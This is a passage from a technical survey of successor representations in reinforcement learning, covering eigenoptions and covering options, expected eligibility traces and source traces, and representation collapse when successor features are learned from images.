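Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, replaced the Laplacian with the SR matrix, M, citing an equivalence that Stachenfeld and colleagues had pointed out in 2014. The order of the eigenvalues flips, so the useful eigenvectors, which have the smallest eigenvalues in the Laplacian, have the largest in M. Those with the largest eigenvalues are less sensitive to errors in an estimated matrix. TD learning can also estimate M when actions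 have random outcomes, and the table storing M doesn't grow with the number of steps observed. The equivalence is exact for a random policy in an environment where each action has only one possible outcome, every move can be reversed and all states have the same number of actions.

### From an eigenvector to an option

An eigenvector assigns a height to every state. To turn it into a behaviour, the agent pays itself for climbing. A step from s to s′ earns

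r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

The agent learns the policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards and ignores the environment's own rewards. It also has an action with value 0 that ends the option. It takes this action in any state where no other action has a positive value, and it can start the option in any other state. Machado and colleagues call the result an eigenoption. Each eigenvector e gives two eigenoptions, because −e is also an eigenvector.

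Paying for differences in height is what makes the option stop. The discounted payments along a path add up to

Σₜ γᵗ ( e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ) ) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ₊₁) − e(s₀)

The first term on the right is a weighted average of the heights of future states. It can't exceed the greatest height, so at the highest state no behaviour has a positive value and the option ends. If the reward were e(s′) alone, the agent could stay at the highest state and collect reward indefinitely. With discounting, an option may also end on a lower peak, because the agent would receive negative rewards on the way down before it earned any positive ones on the next climb.

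On the three-state line, the eigenvector (1, 0, −1) gives a reward of 1 for each step left, so the agent goes to A and stops there. The negative of this vector takes the agent to C. The vector (1, −2, 1) takes the agent from the middle to either end, and its negative brings it back to the middle. The constant vector gives no reward. Larger environments show the same progression from long journeys to short ones. In a standard test with four rooms joined by doorways, the first eigenoptions run between opposite corners, and the fifth is the earliest to end at a doorway.

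### Too few options make things worse

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling measured exploration by diffusion time, the expected number of decisions a random walk needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another, where a decision is either a single move or a whole option. They tested an open ten-by-ten grid, an I-shaped maze and the four rooms, adding eigenoptions in order. Compared with single moves alone, the first few eigenoptions increased diffusion time, and only a larger set reduced it substantially.

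Options can lengthen diffusion time because a single option can undo dozens of steps. Suppose the agent picks uniformly among four moves and four options, and a state lies ten steps from the nearest place where any option ends. To reach it, the agent has to choose moves over options ten times in a row, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. The agent therefore spends much of its time near the corners, where the options end. Options that lead only to doorways, which earlier work had favoured because they help with planning, also lengthened diffusion time in the four rooms, because the agent kept passing between rooms without exploring inside them.

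In the 2017 paper, an agent also learned to get from one corner to the opposite one with Q-learning, using options only to help choose where to go. It did best with 64 options. The evidence on Atari games is anecdotal. The researchers computed 1,024 options from the console's memory and picked out examples afterwards. One option for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, scored 28 points although its reward was unrelated to the score, and options in Montezuma's Revenge headed for ladders, ropes and doors. The program chose each move by looking one step ahead in the emulator, and the examples were selected, so we can learn little from them about how an agent would find or use such options while playing. The 2018 version of the method uses a neural network to learn features from the screen images and estimates their successor features at the same time.

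### Joining the two farthest states

*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) adds options to reduce cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. Choosing the connections that minimise cover time exactly is thought to be NP-hard, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so the method instead lowers a known upper bound, which falls as the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian rises. It takes the eigenvector for that eigenvalue, adds an option from the state where the eigenvector is lowest to the state where it is highest and another back, recomputes the Laplacian for the enlarged graph, and repeats. Each round improves the bound, provided that no other eigenvector shares the eigenvalue.

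On the three-state line, the first round joins A and C. Starting from A and choosing at random among the available moves and options, the agent now needs about 4.2 decisions on average to visit every state, instead of 6.

These covering options have a guarantee that eigenoptions lack, and they need only one eigenvector per round. In *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, Machado and colleagues compared the two methods in the four-rooms environment. With few options, covering options did much better, and a single one already lowered the median diffusion time. With more options, eigenoptions did better. The researchers then combined features of the two methods and found that using several eigenvectors and making options available almost everywhere both eventually helped, although wide availability also creates the sinks.

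Diffusion time overstates the benefit of long options because it counts a twenty-step journey as one decision. So they also ran Q-learning 50 times on each of ten tasks with random starts and goals, counting every step. As few as four eigenoptions sped up learning, but covering options gave no improvement on any task. Each covering option can start in only one state, and an agent in that state still has to choose it.

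The gap widened when the agents had to estimate the SR from their own experience. Eigenoptions still performed well. Covering options raised the average diffusion time because the agent seldom used the option from the previous round. Its new estimate of the SR therefore resembled the old one, and it discovered much the same option again. The theorem about cover time assumes that the agent knows the whole graph, which an exploring agent does not.

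### Repeating the cycle

Machado and colleagues combined the two ideas in an algorithm they call covering eigenoptions. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent collects experience by acting at random. It mostly takes single moves, and 5 per cent of the time it picks one of its options.
2. It updates M by TD learning on all the single steps it has ever stored, including those it took inside options.
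3. It takes the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and chooses the sign that makes the entries add up to less than zero.
4. It learns a policy for the reward e(s′) − e(s), by replaying the stored steps.
5. It adds the resulting option to its set and starts again.

The third step relies on M being incomplete, since the leading eigenvector of a complete M is constant and gives no reward. Suppose the agent starts at A on the three-state line and its first episode takes it through A, A, B, A, A, B and C. It has never left C, so if M fits the stored steps exactly, the row for C is all zeros. The leading eigenvector is then (1, 0.62, 0), which is highest where the agent has spent the most time. After the change of sign, stepping from A to B gives a reward of 0.38 and stepping from B to C gives 0.62. The option therefore leads to the edge of what the agent has explored, and random moves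 from there can go beyond it.

The test used the four rooms with episodes of 100 steps, always starting in the same corner, so that the agent could not see everything in one episode. Each episode was one round. The measure was the number of steps, including those taken inside options, that the agent took to visit every state at least once.

| 100 runs each | Mean steps | Median | Fastest run | Slowest run |
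|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random single moves | 27,032 | 22,397 | 3,328 | 95,118 |
| Covering eigenoptions | 2,301 | 2,070 | 1,067 | 5,793 |

The agent was about twelve times faster on average than random moves, and its slowest run took about a quarter of the steps of the typical random run. Choosing options only 5 per cent of the time probably matters a lot. In the example with a state ten steps from the end of any option, the agent now has a 60 per cent chance of making ten decisions without picking an option. However, the comparison is only with random moves, not with an agent that follows an exploration bonus. It also counts only steps in the environment and leaves out computation, which included 1,000 passes over the stored data for each new option.

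It's also unclear how much of the benefit depends on eigenvectors. Machado and colleagues point to a simpler method that repeats a randomly chosen action for a random number of steps and does remarkably well on Atari games. They reasonably read this as support for options that can start anywhere and vary in length, but it also suggests that persistence alone is quite effective.

### Where the eigenvectors fall short

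An SR learned in a small region describes only that region. If the episode on the line had ended one step earlier, at B, the leading eigenvector would have been (1, 1, 0), and no step in the agent's memory would have been rewarded, although C is right next to B. The algorithm cannot reward the agent for going somewhere it has never been, so it relies on random moves to reach new states. This works in the four rooms because a few random steps from a doorway usually lead into the next room. If reaching new states required a long and exact sequence of moves, an option would only bring the agent to the start of the sequence.

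The link with the Laplacian no longer holds when some moves cannot be undone. Suppose three states form a ring, and the agent can only go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. M still exists, but its eigenvalues are 10 and 0.54 ± 0.29i. The eigenvectors of the complex pair contain complex numbers, so they don't give each state a real value that the agent can try to increase. Covering options cause a mild form of this problem, because a state where an option starts has five choices and the others have four. To deal with this, Machado and colleagues averaged M with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), and saw little effect in the four rooms. In the ring, though, the average makes all three states equally far apart, even though going from A to C takes two steps and going back takes one. The approximation is safe only if nearly all moves are reversible.

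The method also produces too many eigenoptions, up to twice as many as there are states, and the agent has to learn a policy for each one it uses. In the four rooms, combining a few of them with the option keyboard reduced the number needed to beat random moves from 12 to 4. Computing all the eigenvectors of M also takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. For large problems, researchers instead train a neural network to output the leading eigenvectors of the Laplacian, using a loss that encourages similar outputs for successive states and different outputs for unrelated ones.

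Eigenoptions ignore rewards, so they may lead an exploring agent across a region with penalties. Tse and colleagues instead computed them from the default representation, which has the same eigenvectors as the successor representation when the reward is constant. Their agents earned more reward while exploring environments with areas to avoid.

### An SR built over options

The methods above use the SR to find options. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* instead uses options to build an SR that is meant to depend less on the agent's policy. When a goal moves within a building, many of the agent's single steps change, but its larger choices, such as which doorway to go through, often stay the same.

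The hierarchical SR still counts discounted visits to single states, but its learning rule treats an option as one long step. If the agent starts an option in s and it ends τ steps later in s_τ, the update for every state j is

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η( Σₖ γᵏ 1(sₖ = j) + γ^τ M(s_τ, j) − M(s, j) ), summing over k = 0, …, τ − 1

On the three-state line, an option from A to C moves row A towards (1, 0.9, 0) plus 0.81 times row C. This updates row A directly from row C, without first updating row B. The update is a contraction, so repeating it brings any starting matrix closer to a single fixed point.

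In the main test, agents in the four rooms learned to reach one goal, ten steps from the start, and then a second goal 18 steps away. They used rows of the ordinary or the hierarchical SR as input to a linear version of Q-learning, and kept updating the SR as they learned. All of them could choose among the same eight eigenoptions, so the options alone cannot explain a difference. Over 20 runs, agents using the hierarchical SR needed significantly fewer episodes to adapt to the new goal, relative to the number they had needed for the first. The hierarchical SR matrix also changed significantly less between the two tasks. Part of that stability may come from its update rule, which changes only the row for the state where an option began, while the ordinary SR changes a row at every step. But the update rule is a less likely explanation for another result, that the hierarchical rows learned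 for the first goal also fit the optimal values for the second goal better.

The advantage held in four other mazes, and also when agents started without options and built eigenoptions along the way. Eigenoptions worked best, options leading to random places were slightly worse, and covering options were much weaker. Transfer improved sharply when the number of eigenoptions rose from four to eight, but changed little with further increases up to 32.

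The researchers also compressed the matrix into a smaller set of features by averaging the hierarchical SRs of several practice tasks and applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a matrix into two with no negative entries. Each feature was active in a limited area, with strong activity around doorways. Ordinary eigenvectors spread over the whole environment, so correcting a value in one room disturbs the values in another. Agents with the compressed features learned new goals faster than agents with any features derived from the ordinary SR. The same factorisation gave poor features when applied to the ordinary SR, because states within a room have almost identical rows, which leaves the factorisation little to separate.

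The compressed features performed about as well as GPI with a stored SR for each practice task (p = 0.199, ten runs), and combining the two worked better than either alone. As the maze grew, agents using exploration bonuses computed from the hierarchical SR still covered most of it, while agents using bonuses from the ordinary SR covered less and less.

All these experiments use small mazes with a table entry for every state. The strongest results also assume that the agent knows the environment beforehand and that its layout stays fixed. The hierarchical SR still depends on a policy, though less strongly, because it is computed for a particular way of choosing options. If a doorway closed, every option that passed through it would also be wrong, and the agent would have to rebuild its options before it could repair the matrix.

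## Assigning credit to states that could have led to a reward

The methods so far mostly use the rows of M, but an agent can use the columns for credit assignment. Each column contains the expected discounted visits to one state from every state. When the reward at that state is higher than expected, the column shows which states' values should rise, including states the agent did not pass through this time.

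### Credit for the path just taken

One-step TD learning moves information about a reward back only one state per walk. TD(λ) speeds this up with an eligibility trace, the same kind of fading record that Gershman and colleagues used for learning M. The trace e has one entry per state and starts each episode at zero. After every step from s to s′, the agent updates the trace and then the values, for every state j:

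e(j) ← γλe(j) + 1(s = j)

V(j) ← V(j) + αδe(j)

Here δ is the TD error, α is the learning rate, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes the trace fade faster than discounting alone would. With λ = 0, only s has a non-zero entry, which gives the one-step rule. With λ = 1, the errors that reach the state visited at time t add up to

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + … = Gₜ − V(sₜ)

where Gₜ is the discounted reward the agent actually collects from time t onwards. The estimates for later states cancel, because each appears in two neighbouring errors with opposite signs. If the agent saves its updates until the end of the episode, TD(1) therefore makes the same total change as the Monte Carlo method, an equivalence derived in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020).

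Suppose an environment has two entrances, A1 and A2, which the agent uses equally often. Both lead to B and then to C, where the episode ends. All values start at zero, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and α = 0.1. The agent enters through A1 and, for the first time, finds a reward of 10 at C. The trace is 1 at C, 0.9 at B, 0.81 at A1 and 0 at A2. The value of A1 therefore rises by 0.81, while the value of A2 stays at zero even though A2 leads to the same reward.

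### Credit for the paths that usually lead there

The proposal of van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, is to replace the trace with its average over all the ways the agent arrives at the current state:

z(s) = E( eₜ | sₜ = s )

Their algorithm, ET(λ), does the following at each step from s to s′:

1. It computes the TD error δ from the reward and the two value estimates.
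2. It updates the ordinary trace e, exactly as TD(λ) does.
3. It moves its stored estimate of z(s) a little towards e, by β(e − z(s)), where β is a second learning rate.
4. It changes the value of every state j by αδz(s)(j), using the stored estimate instead of e.

In the example, the trace at C has 0.81 for A1 on half the visits and 0.81 for A2 on the other half, so the expected trace has 0.405 for each.

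| State | Ordinary trace at C, after entering through A1 | Expected trace at C | Column of M for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can learn z before it finds any reward, as it can learn M. If the agent stores values in a table, z has one entry for every pair of states, so it needs about as much memory as M.

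The last two columns of the table differ because M answers a question about the future and z a question about the past. M(A1, C) is 0.81 because every walk from A1 reaches C two steps later. The expected trace is 0.405 because only half of the walks that reach C began at A1. To derive the general relation, write the expected trace as a sum over how long ago the agent was in j:

z(s)(j) = Σₙ (γλ)ⁿ Pr( sₜ₋ₙ = j | sₜ = s )

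Let d(j) be the share of its time that the agent spends in j, and assume that these shares are stable. By Bayes' rule, the probability in the sum equals d(j) times the probability of getting from j to s in n steps, divided by d(s). The n-step probabilities, weighted by (γλ)ⁿ and added up, are an SR with γλ in place of γ, so

z(s)(j) = ( d(j) / d(s) ) · M_γλ(j, s)

The expected trace is therefore the SR's column with each state's entry weighted by how often the agent visits that state. The agent visits A1 half as often as C, so A1's entry falls from 0.81 to 0.405. In episodic environments, d(j) is the average number of visits per episode.

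*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) proves that this relation also holds for continuous states, where the successor measure replaces M, for an agent that has settled into a stable pattern of visits. The same theorem shows that the average TD(λ) update after a given step equals the update the agent would make with M_γλ, which for TD(1) is the ordinary M. An ordinary trace is thus an unbiased but noisy sample of the weighted column, because it depends on the path the agent happened to take. The paper suggests using the real trace for the last few steps and a learned M for the more distant past.

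### The same update on average, with less noise

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that replacing e with z leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance. The proof requires the state to be Markov, meaning that it contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Given the present state s, the trace e depends only on what happened before, and δ depends only on the reward and the next state. The two are then independent, so

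E( δe | s ) = E( δ | s ) E( e | s ) = E( δz(s) | s )

For the variance it is enough to compare the average squares, since the means are equal. For any state j,

E( δ²e(j)² | s ) = E( δ² | s ) · ( z(s)(j)² + Var( e(j) | s ) ) ≥ E( δ² | s ) · z(s)(j)²

The right-hand side is the average square of the update with the expected trace. The difference is zero only if the trace at s is always the same or δ is always zero. In the example with a TD error of 10 at C and α = 1, the ordinary update to A1 is 8.1 half the time and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 4.05 and a variance of 16.4. With the expected trace, the update is always 4.05. The result also holds for an estimate of z that averages the traces from past visits, and for other kinds of trace that fade or accumulate differently.

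This theorem compares single updates made from the same value estimates, and lower variance per update doesn't always mean faster learning. Suppose the reward at C is always 10, the agent already knows z, and α = 1. After one rewarded walk through A1, the ordinary trace sets A1 to its correct value of 8.1 and leaves A2 at zero. The expected trace sets both to 4.05. With either trace, the agent needs a walk through A2 to correct A2's value, and with the expected trace it also needs another walk through A1.

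In an experiment in *Selective Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Borsa and colleagues, 2022), an agent moved at random in a small grid while learning the values of two other policies. This requires scaling the trace by how likely each policy was to take the same actions. When reaching a goal always gave a reward of 10, TD(λ) learned faster than ET(λ), which uses expected traces. When the reward was 10,000 once in a thousand times and otherwise zero, expected traces reduced both the variance and the error. Expected traces seem most useful when outcomes are noisy and many different paths lead to them.

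### From a grid to two Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues began with a grid in which the agent moves randomly right or down, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, where it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The first reward came in the seventh episode. One-step TD then updated only the last state, while TD(λ) updated the states visited in that episode. ET(λ) also updated the states visited in the six unrewarded episodes. Over the following thousands of episodes, ET(λ) converged faster than both one-step TD, which was slow, and TD(λ), which was noisy.

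The next test isolates the benefit of sharing information between paths. Each episode starts in the same state and enters one of m identical chains at random. After four steps the chains join in one state, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 or −1 with probability 0.1. All other steps give a reward of 1. The researchers ran 1,024 episodes with m between 1 and 128, repeated each test ten times, and chose the best learning rate and λ for each method.

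The error of TD(λ) grew quickly with the number of chains, while that of ET(λ) grew much less. With 128 chains, the agent enters each one only about eight times. A long ordinary trace therefore estimates a chain's value from about eight samples of the noisy final reward, whereas the expected trace passes every final reward on to all the chains. ET(λ) had the advantage at every λ with 8, 32 and 128 chains. With 32 chains, it also worked well at every learning rate tested, while TD(λ) needed the right combination of learning rate and λ. ET(λ) kept its advantage when the chains were lengthened to 16 steps and states were described by features, such as the chain and the position along it, instead of each having its own entry.

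"Expected Eligibility Traces" tests expected traces on Atari games, using a neural network that computes action values. A full expected trace would need a prediction for each of the network's millions of weights, so the agent learned one only for the last layer, where the value is a weighted sum of features, and kept ordinary traces for the rest. The agents learned from a single stream of play, without replaying old experience. On Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with expected traces learned faster than the same agent with ordinary traces at various learning rates, with ten runs each. Two games are too few to show a general gain, especially as both reward the player fairly often. The paper presents the runs as evidence that the idea extends to deep networks, not as an attempt at competitive scores.

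### Full credit for every possible source

An agent can also use the column of M without the weights. *Source Traces for Temporal Difference Learning* (Pitis, 2018) calls this column the source trace. After an error at C, the agent changes the values of both A1 and A2 in proportion to 0.81 times that error, which is the amount by which both values are wrong.

If the agent knew the average TD error at every state, a single update with source traces would give the exact values whatever the starting estimates V₀ were:

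V₀ + M(R + γPV₀ − V₀) = V₀ + M(R − (I − γP)V₀) = V₀ + MR − V₀ = MR

A real agent sees one state at a time, and an update from one state can make another state's value worse. In Pitis's counterexample, an agent moves at random between two states that have no rewards, with γ = 0.5. If the estimates are 10 and −10, an update from the first state changes them to −5 and −15, moving the second further from its true value of zero. An update from the second state then brings both to zero. Pitis proves that such updates converge when the values are stored in a table, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the estimate of M is close enough to the true one. SRs that cover only a few future steps can meet this condition, and so can the identity matrix, which gives one-step TD.

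Blier and colleagues give another justification for source traces. They consider an agent that estimates transitions and rewards by counting and recomputes all the values after each observation, and show that a new step from s changes the value of each state j by approximately δM(j, s)/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to s. Source traces with a learning rate of 1/n(s) therefore make nearly the same correction as this model-based agent, without solving for the values again.

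The drawback is noise, because every random transition now affects all possible predecessors at full strength. In the example, the source trace moves A1 and A2 twice as far as the expected trace does, as if their learning rate had doubled. Pitis tested source traces with a known M. In three-dimensional grids of 1,000 states, they clearly outperformed TD(λ) at a well-chosen learning rate. In random environments with 100 states, however, versions with a shorter lookahead did best after 50,000 steps, and one-step TD appeared to eventually overtake full source traces at every fixed learning rate.

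Learning the columns directly from past visits adds noise too, because the agent has to correct for how often it visits each state. The agent visits B twice as often as A1, so a walk through A1 gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for A1's entry in B's column, and a walk through A2 gives 0. The average is the correct 0.9. Dayan's row-by-row TD rule avoids this correction but uses new information more slowly. Pitis found that the column rule was better early in learning, and that applying both rules at every step worked best.

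Source traces don't depend on the order of the agent's experience, so unlike ordinary traces, they work with replay of single, unconnected steps. Pitis measured how many steps an agent needed in the three-dimensional grids to bring its value error below each of three levels. Agents with replay replayed three old steps after each new one.

| Method | Error 3.0 | Error 2.0 | Error 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
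| One-step TD | 154 | 465 | 979 |
| One-step TD with replay | 58 | 161 | 319 |
| Learned source traces | 58 | 158 | 335 |
| Learned source traces with replay | 41 | 100 | 189 |

Source traces reduced the number of steps the agent needed by about as much as replay did, and combining them reduced it further. These comparisons leave out computation, although each source update changes the value of every state.

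### Learning the trace one step at a time

ET(λ) as described above learns z from complete traces, so it needs experience in its original order. The expected trace also satisfies an equation like the one for M, with time reversed. Bailey and Mattar (2022), in *Predecessor Features*, use it to learn from single steps. After a step from s to s′, the target for z(s′) is

x(s′) + γλz(s)

where x(s′) is the feature vector of s′, or a one-hot vector if each state has its own entry. If z(B) already has 0.45 for each entrance, one step from B to C gives a target of 0.405 for both A1 and A2, whichever entrance the agent used. The result is a vector of discounted features from the agent's past, the mirror image of successor features. Van Hasselt and colleagues had described the same variant as a way of combining expected traces with replay.

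Bailey and Mattar tested two algorithms. One learns M by TD and spreads each error along the corresponding column of M, as source traces do, while the other learns the predecessor features themselves. They tried the column method on a simulation of Plinko, in which a ball falls through a six-by-six grid and earns a reward only if it lands in one particular slot. It approached the true values faster than TD(λ) at all settings except a very low learning rate for M, where it started behind and later caught up. On Cartpole, a standard pole-balancing task, predecessor features learned from single steps did only slightly better than expected traces learned from complete traces. Both environments are too small to tell whether the single-step version is better in general.

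### Splitting the λ-return

The forward version of TD(λ) moves the value of a state towards its λ-return, a weighted mixture of targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. The gap between the λ-return and the current estimate is the sum of the coming TD errors, each discounted by γλ per step. Chen (2021), in *On Successor Representations for Value Learning*, treats these errors like rewards. If δ̄(j) is the average TD error at state j, then

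E( λ-return − V(s) ) = Σⱼ M_γλ(s, j) δ̄(j)

Chen's method uses rows again. It updates A1 from the errors at the states that follow it, weighted by the entries in A1's row, whereas a source trace sends the error at C back to A1. In the example, A1's row has 0.81 for C, so an error of 10 at C gives a correction of 8.1. With either method, the agent can use errors from states it did not reach on its latest walk.

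Chen tested this on a standard 19-state random walk, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the right-hand end, and averaged the results over 50 runs. After ten episodes, the method had a lower error than ordinary λ-returns over a wide range of learning rates, both with a known M_γλ and with one it learned at the same time, though the learned version was less stable. Chen acknowledges that the implementation can introduce bias, because it draws errors from the latest episode without correcting for how often each state occurs in it.

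The same experiments included an agent that multiplied its learned M by the true rewards, as in V = MR. In a version with γ = 0.8, the two agents learned the same matrix with the same errors, but Chen's method approached the true values much faster because V = MR turns every error in M into an error in the values. A method that uses M only to distribute TD errors stops changing the values on average once they are correct, because the average TD error is then zero everywhere. Chen proves that the true values are the only fixed point for any invertible estimate of M, however inaccurate. An inaccurate estimate can still make learning slow or unstable, and Blier and colleagues note that negative eigenvalues in it cause divergence. Pitis compared the two uses of M in the three-dimensional grids and found that V = MR learned faster at first but the direct updates later overtook it.

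Chen also concludes that an SR in the hippocampus could speed up ordinary learning about a single set of rewards, though researchers usually explain it by its use when rewards change. Evidence that place cells encode an SR would fit an SR with a discount of γλ equally well.

### When the average path misleads

The proof for expected traces fails if the agent's observations don't reveal the state. Suppose A1 contains a key and the agent gets a reward of 10 at C only if it has the key, while B and C look the same with or without it. The true values are 8.1 for A1 and 0 for A2. TD(1) learns these values because the ordinary trace records which entrance the agent used. The expected trace at C credits both entrances equally, whether or not the agent gets the reward, so ET(1) settles at 4.05 for each.

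This is also the solution of one-step TD, and van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the two solutions match in general when the values and expected traces are linear. If z(s) = Θx(s) for a fixed matrix Θ, learning stops when E(δΘx(s)) = 0. When Θ is invertible, this is equivalent to E(δx(s)) = 0, the fixed point of one-step TD. The agent loses no accuracy with a table of Markov states, because one-step TD and TD(λ) then have the same solution, but with coarser features it loses the accuracy that a high λ might have provided.

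Their remedy is a mixed trace with a parameter η between 0 and 1:

yₜ = (1 − η)z(sₜ) + η(γλyₜ₋₁ + x(sₜ))

With η = 0 this is the expected trace, and with η = 1 it is the ordinary trace. For values in between, the linear algorithm has the same fixed point as TD(λη), under a similar condition on Θ. Raising η therefore lets the agent distinguish histories again, but brings back the noise of individual paths.

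Chelu and colleagues vary η from state to state, relying on the expected trace where it is likely to be accurate. They tested this on a version of Ms. Pac-Man in which random noise replaced the screen half the time. An agent with ordinary expected traces did far worse than on the normal game, but it recovered its earlier performance when it ignored the noisy screens in its updates and adjusted λ and η to match. They ran each version only five times, and they told the agent which screens were noisy, which a robot with a faulty camera would have to work out for itself.

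They also show that ignoring some states can make learning diverge unless the agent adjusts λ as well. Suppose two states have estimated values of w and 2w, and the agent updates only on steps from the first to the second. With no rewards, one-step TD moves the first state's estimate toward 2γw, which is greater than w if w is positive and γ is above one half. The estimates then grow without limit, because the agent never makes the updates from the second state that would bring them down.

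A changing policy causes a different problem, since z describes the paths of the policy that produced it. If the agent comes to prefer A1, the correct trace at C moves towards 0.81 for A1 and 0 for A2, but the stored trace lags behind. In a neural network, the features also change during learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that performance on the Atari games improved when the trace tracked these changes quickly, and used a high learning rate of 0.1 for it. Pitis notes the same problem for source traces and suggests either storing one M per policy or hoping that small changes in policy change M only slightly.

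The fork from the earlier example shows how an expected trace behaves when the agent learns about rewards away from its usual path. The agent had tried both turns at F on walks from A, so a trace over states and actions has 0.81 for going on from A both at B and at C. Suppose the reward of 1 moves from B to C, and the agent finds this out by starting at each of them. With α = 1, the update at B lowers the value of going on by 0.81 and the update at C raises it by 0.81. The value stays at 0.81, which is correct, while the values of the two turns at F swap. The ordinary SR failed on this change. But if C gains a reward of 1 while B keeps its own, the same procedure raises the value of going on to 1.62, although the agent can collect only one of the rewards. The trace reflects that the agent came from A whenever it was at C, but not how rarely a walk from A ends there. The agent corrects the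 mistake only by walking from A again.

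## Learning successor features from images without collapse

An agent that sees only images has to learn the features φ as well as their discounted sums ψ. The obvious way is to train one network to produce both with the TD rule, which reduces the squared length of the error φ(s) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s). But a network that outputs zeros for every image satisfies this rule perfectly:

0 + γ · 0 − 0 = 0

Scaling every φ to length 1 rules out the all-zero solution, but the error can still be zero. If φ is the same vector c for all images and ψ is c/(1 − γ), the error is c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0. All states then have the same value under any reward weights, so the agent has no basis for choosing an action. This failure is called representation collapse. It can't happen when a designer supplies φ, which is one reason so much work on successor features starts from given features. *Robust Successor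 Features* (2026) still uses given features and lists collapse as an obstacle to learning φ jointly.

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, showed collapse in a two-room grid. They tracked the average cosine similarity between pairs of ψ vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average approached 1 during training, and the agent performed poorly. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores, two standard measures of how well data separate into clusters, also indicated collapse.

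Collapse can be partial, with different states getting nearly the same features. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that features trained to predict the next state's features never became identical but grew more similar during training. Suppose two states have the features (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1). A reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second requires the weights (1, −9.95), which multiply any error in the second entry of ψ by about ten. The reward is still linear in the features, but the agent can only use it if ψ is very accurate.

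### What the earlier remedies cost

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, trained φ on two other tasks: predicting the reward as φ·w, and giving a decoder network enough information to reconstruct the input image. A constant φ would fail the second task, because the decoder would produce the same image every time. At each step they updated φ, w and the decoder on these tasks, then froze them and updated ψ. In a grid maze and a three-dimensional map with four rooms, their agent did about as well as a DQN. When they raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3, the agent had to relearn only w. They still listed learning features that distinguish states as one of the method's major issues.

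Reconstruction loss adds up the error over all pixels, so small objects have little effect on it. In a ten-by-ten maze seen from above, the agent fills about one per cent of the image, so a decoder that always draws the empty maze gets nearly every pixel right while ignoring the agent, the only thing that changes. But the loss provides a training signal before any reward arrives, and the Atari agent with the SR bonus depended on a similar signal.

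Kulkarni and colleagues block the gradient from ψ into φ, which is enough on its own to stop the TD rule from causing collapse. But φ then learns only from other losses the designer adds, and without any it keeps its random initial weights. Jajoo and colleagues tried such random features on a simulated two-legged walker, which scored 75 points for running, compared with 334 to 451 with three kinds of learned features.

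Another remedy penalises the features of unrelated states for being alike. The version that Chua and colleagues tested adds the loss

E‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + λ E( (φ(s)·φ(j))² − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(j)‖² )

where s′ is the state after s, and j is a random state. The first part draws successive states together. The second pushes random pairs towards right angles and keeps the vectors from shrinking. The loss prevents collapse, but it adds computation, since a batch of 256 images contains 32,640 pairs, and it constrains φ in ways that may have nothing to do with the task.

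The last option is to pretrain φ. In APS, a method by Liu and Abbeel, the agent explores without rewards, using losses that encourage varied features, before it starts on its task. If the environment later changes, the agent needs a signal that this has happened and another round of pretraining.

### Two losses and a blocked gradient

Chua and colleagues dropped the TD rule for ψ altogether. In their network, an encoder turns the image into 256 numbers, and φ is this vector scaled to length 1. A second part takes the unscaled numbers together with w and outputs ψ for each action. The value of an action is ψ·w, as usual. Training uses two losses:

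L_w = ½( R(s) − φ(s)·w )²

L_ψ = ½( R(s) + γ max_b ψ(s′, b)·w − ψ(s, a)·w )²

The first loss updates only w, with φ held constant. The second is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which updates ψ and the encoder, and therefore φ, with the target (everything before the last minus sign) held fixed.

Collapsed features can no longer bring L_ψ to zero when rewards differ between states. If φ and ψ were constant, every action would have the same value q, and L_ψ would be zero everywhere only if R(s) = (1 − γ)q in every state. No q satisfies this when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Chua and colleagues also block the gradient from L_w into φ, arguing that this loss can otherwise drive the features towards zero when rewards are rare. Their agent learned worse in a three-dimensional maze without this block.

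They also argue that the result is true successor features, because the gradient of L_ψ is the gradient of the usual TD loss projected onto w. I think this proves less than they say, because the projection removes every error orthogonal to w.

In the chain with water at B and food at C, the correct ψ(A) is (0.9, 0.81) and the weights are 5 for water and 10 for food. The vector (2.5, 0.01) gives the same value, 12.6, so L_ψ is the same for both. If thirst then raises the weight on water to 20, the correct value is 26.1, but the wrong vector gives 50.1. Because w changes during training and is also an input to the network, some of these errors may be corrected, but the two losses don't guarantee it.

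The method also learns nothing until the agent finds a reward, because until then w = 0 makes both losses zero whatever the features are. Dayan's agent, by contrast, learned useful predictions while wandering without reward.

### Mazes, robots and changing tasks

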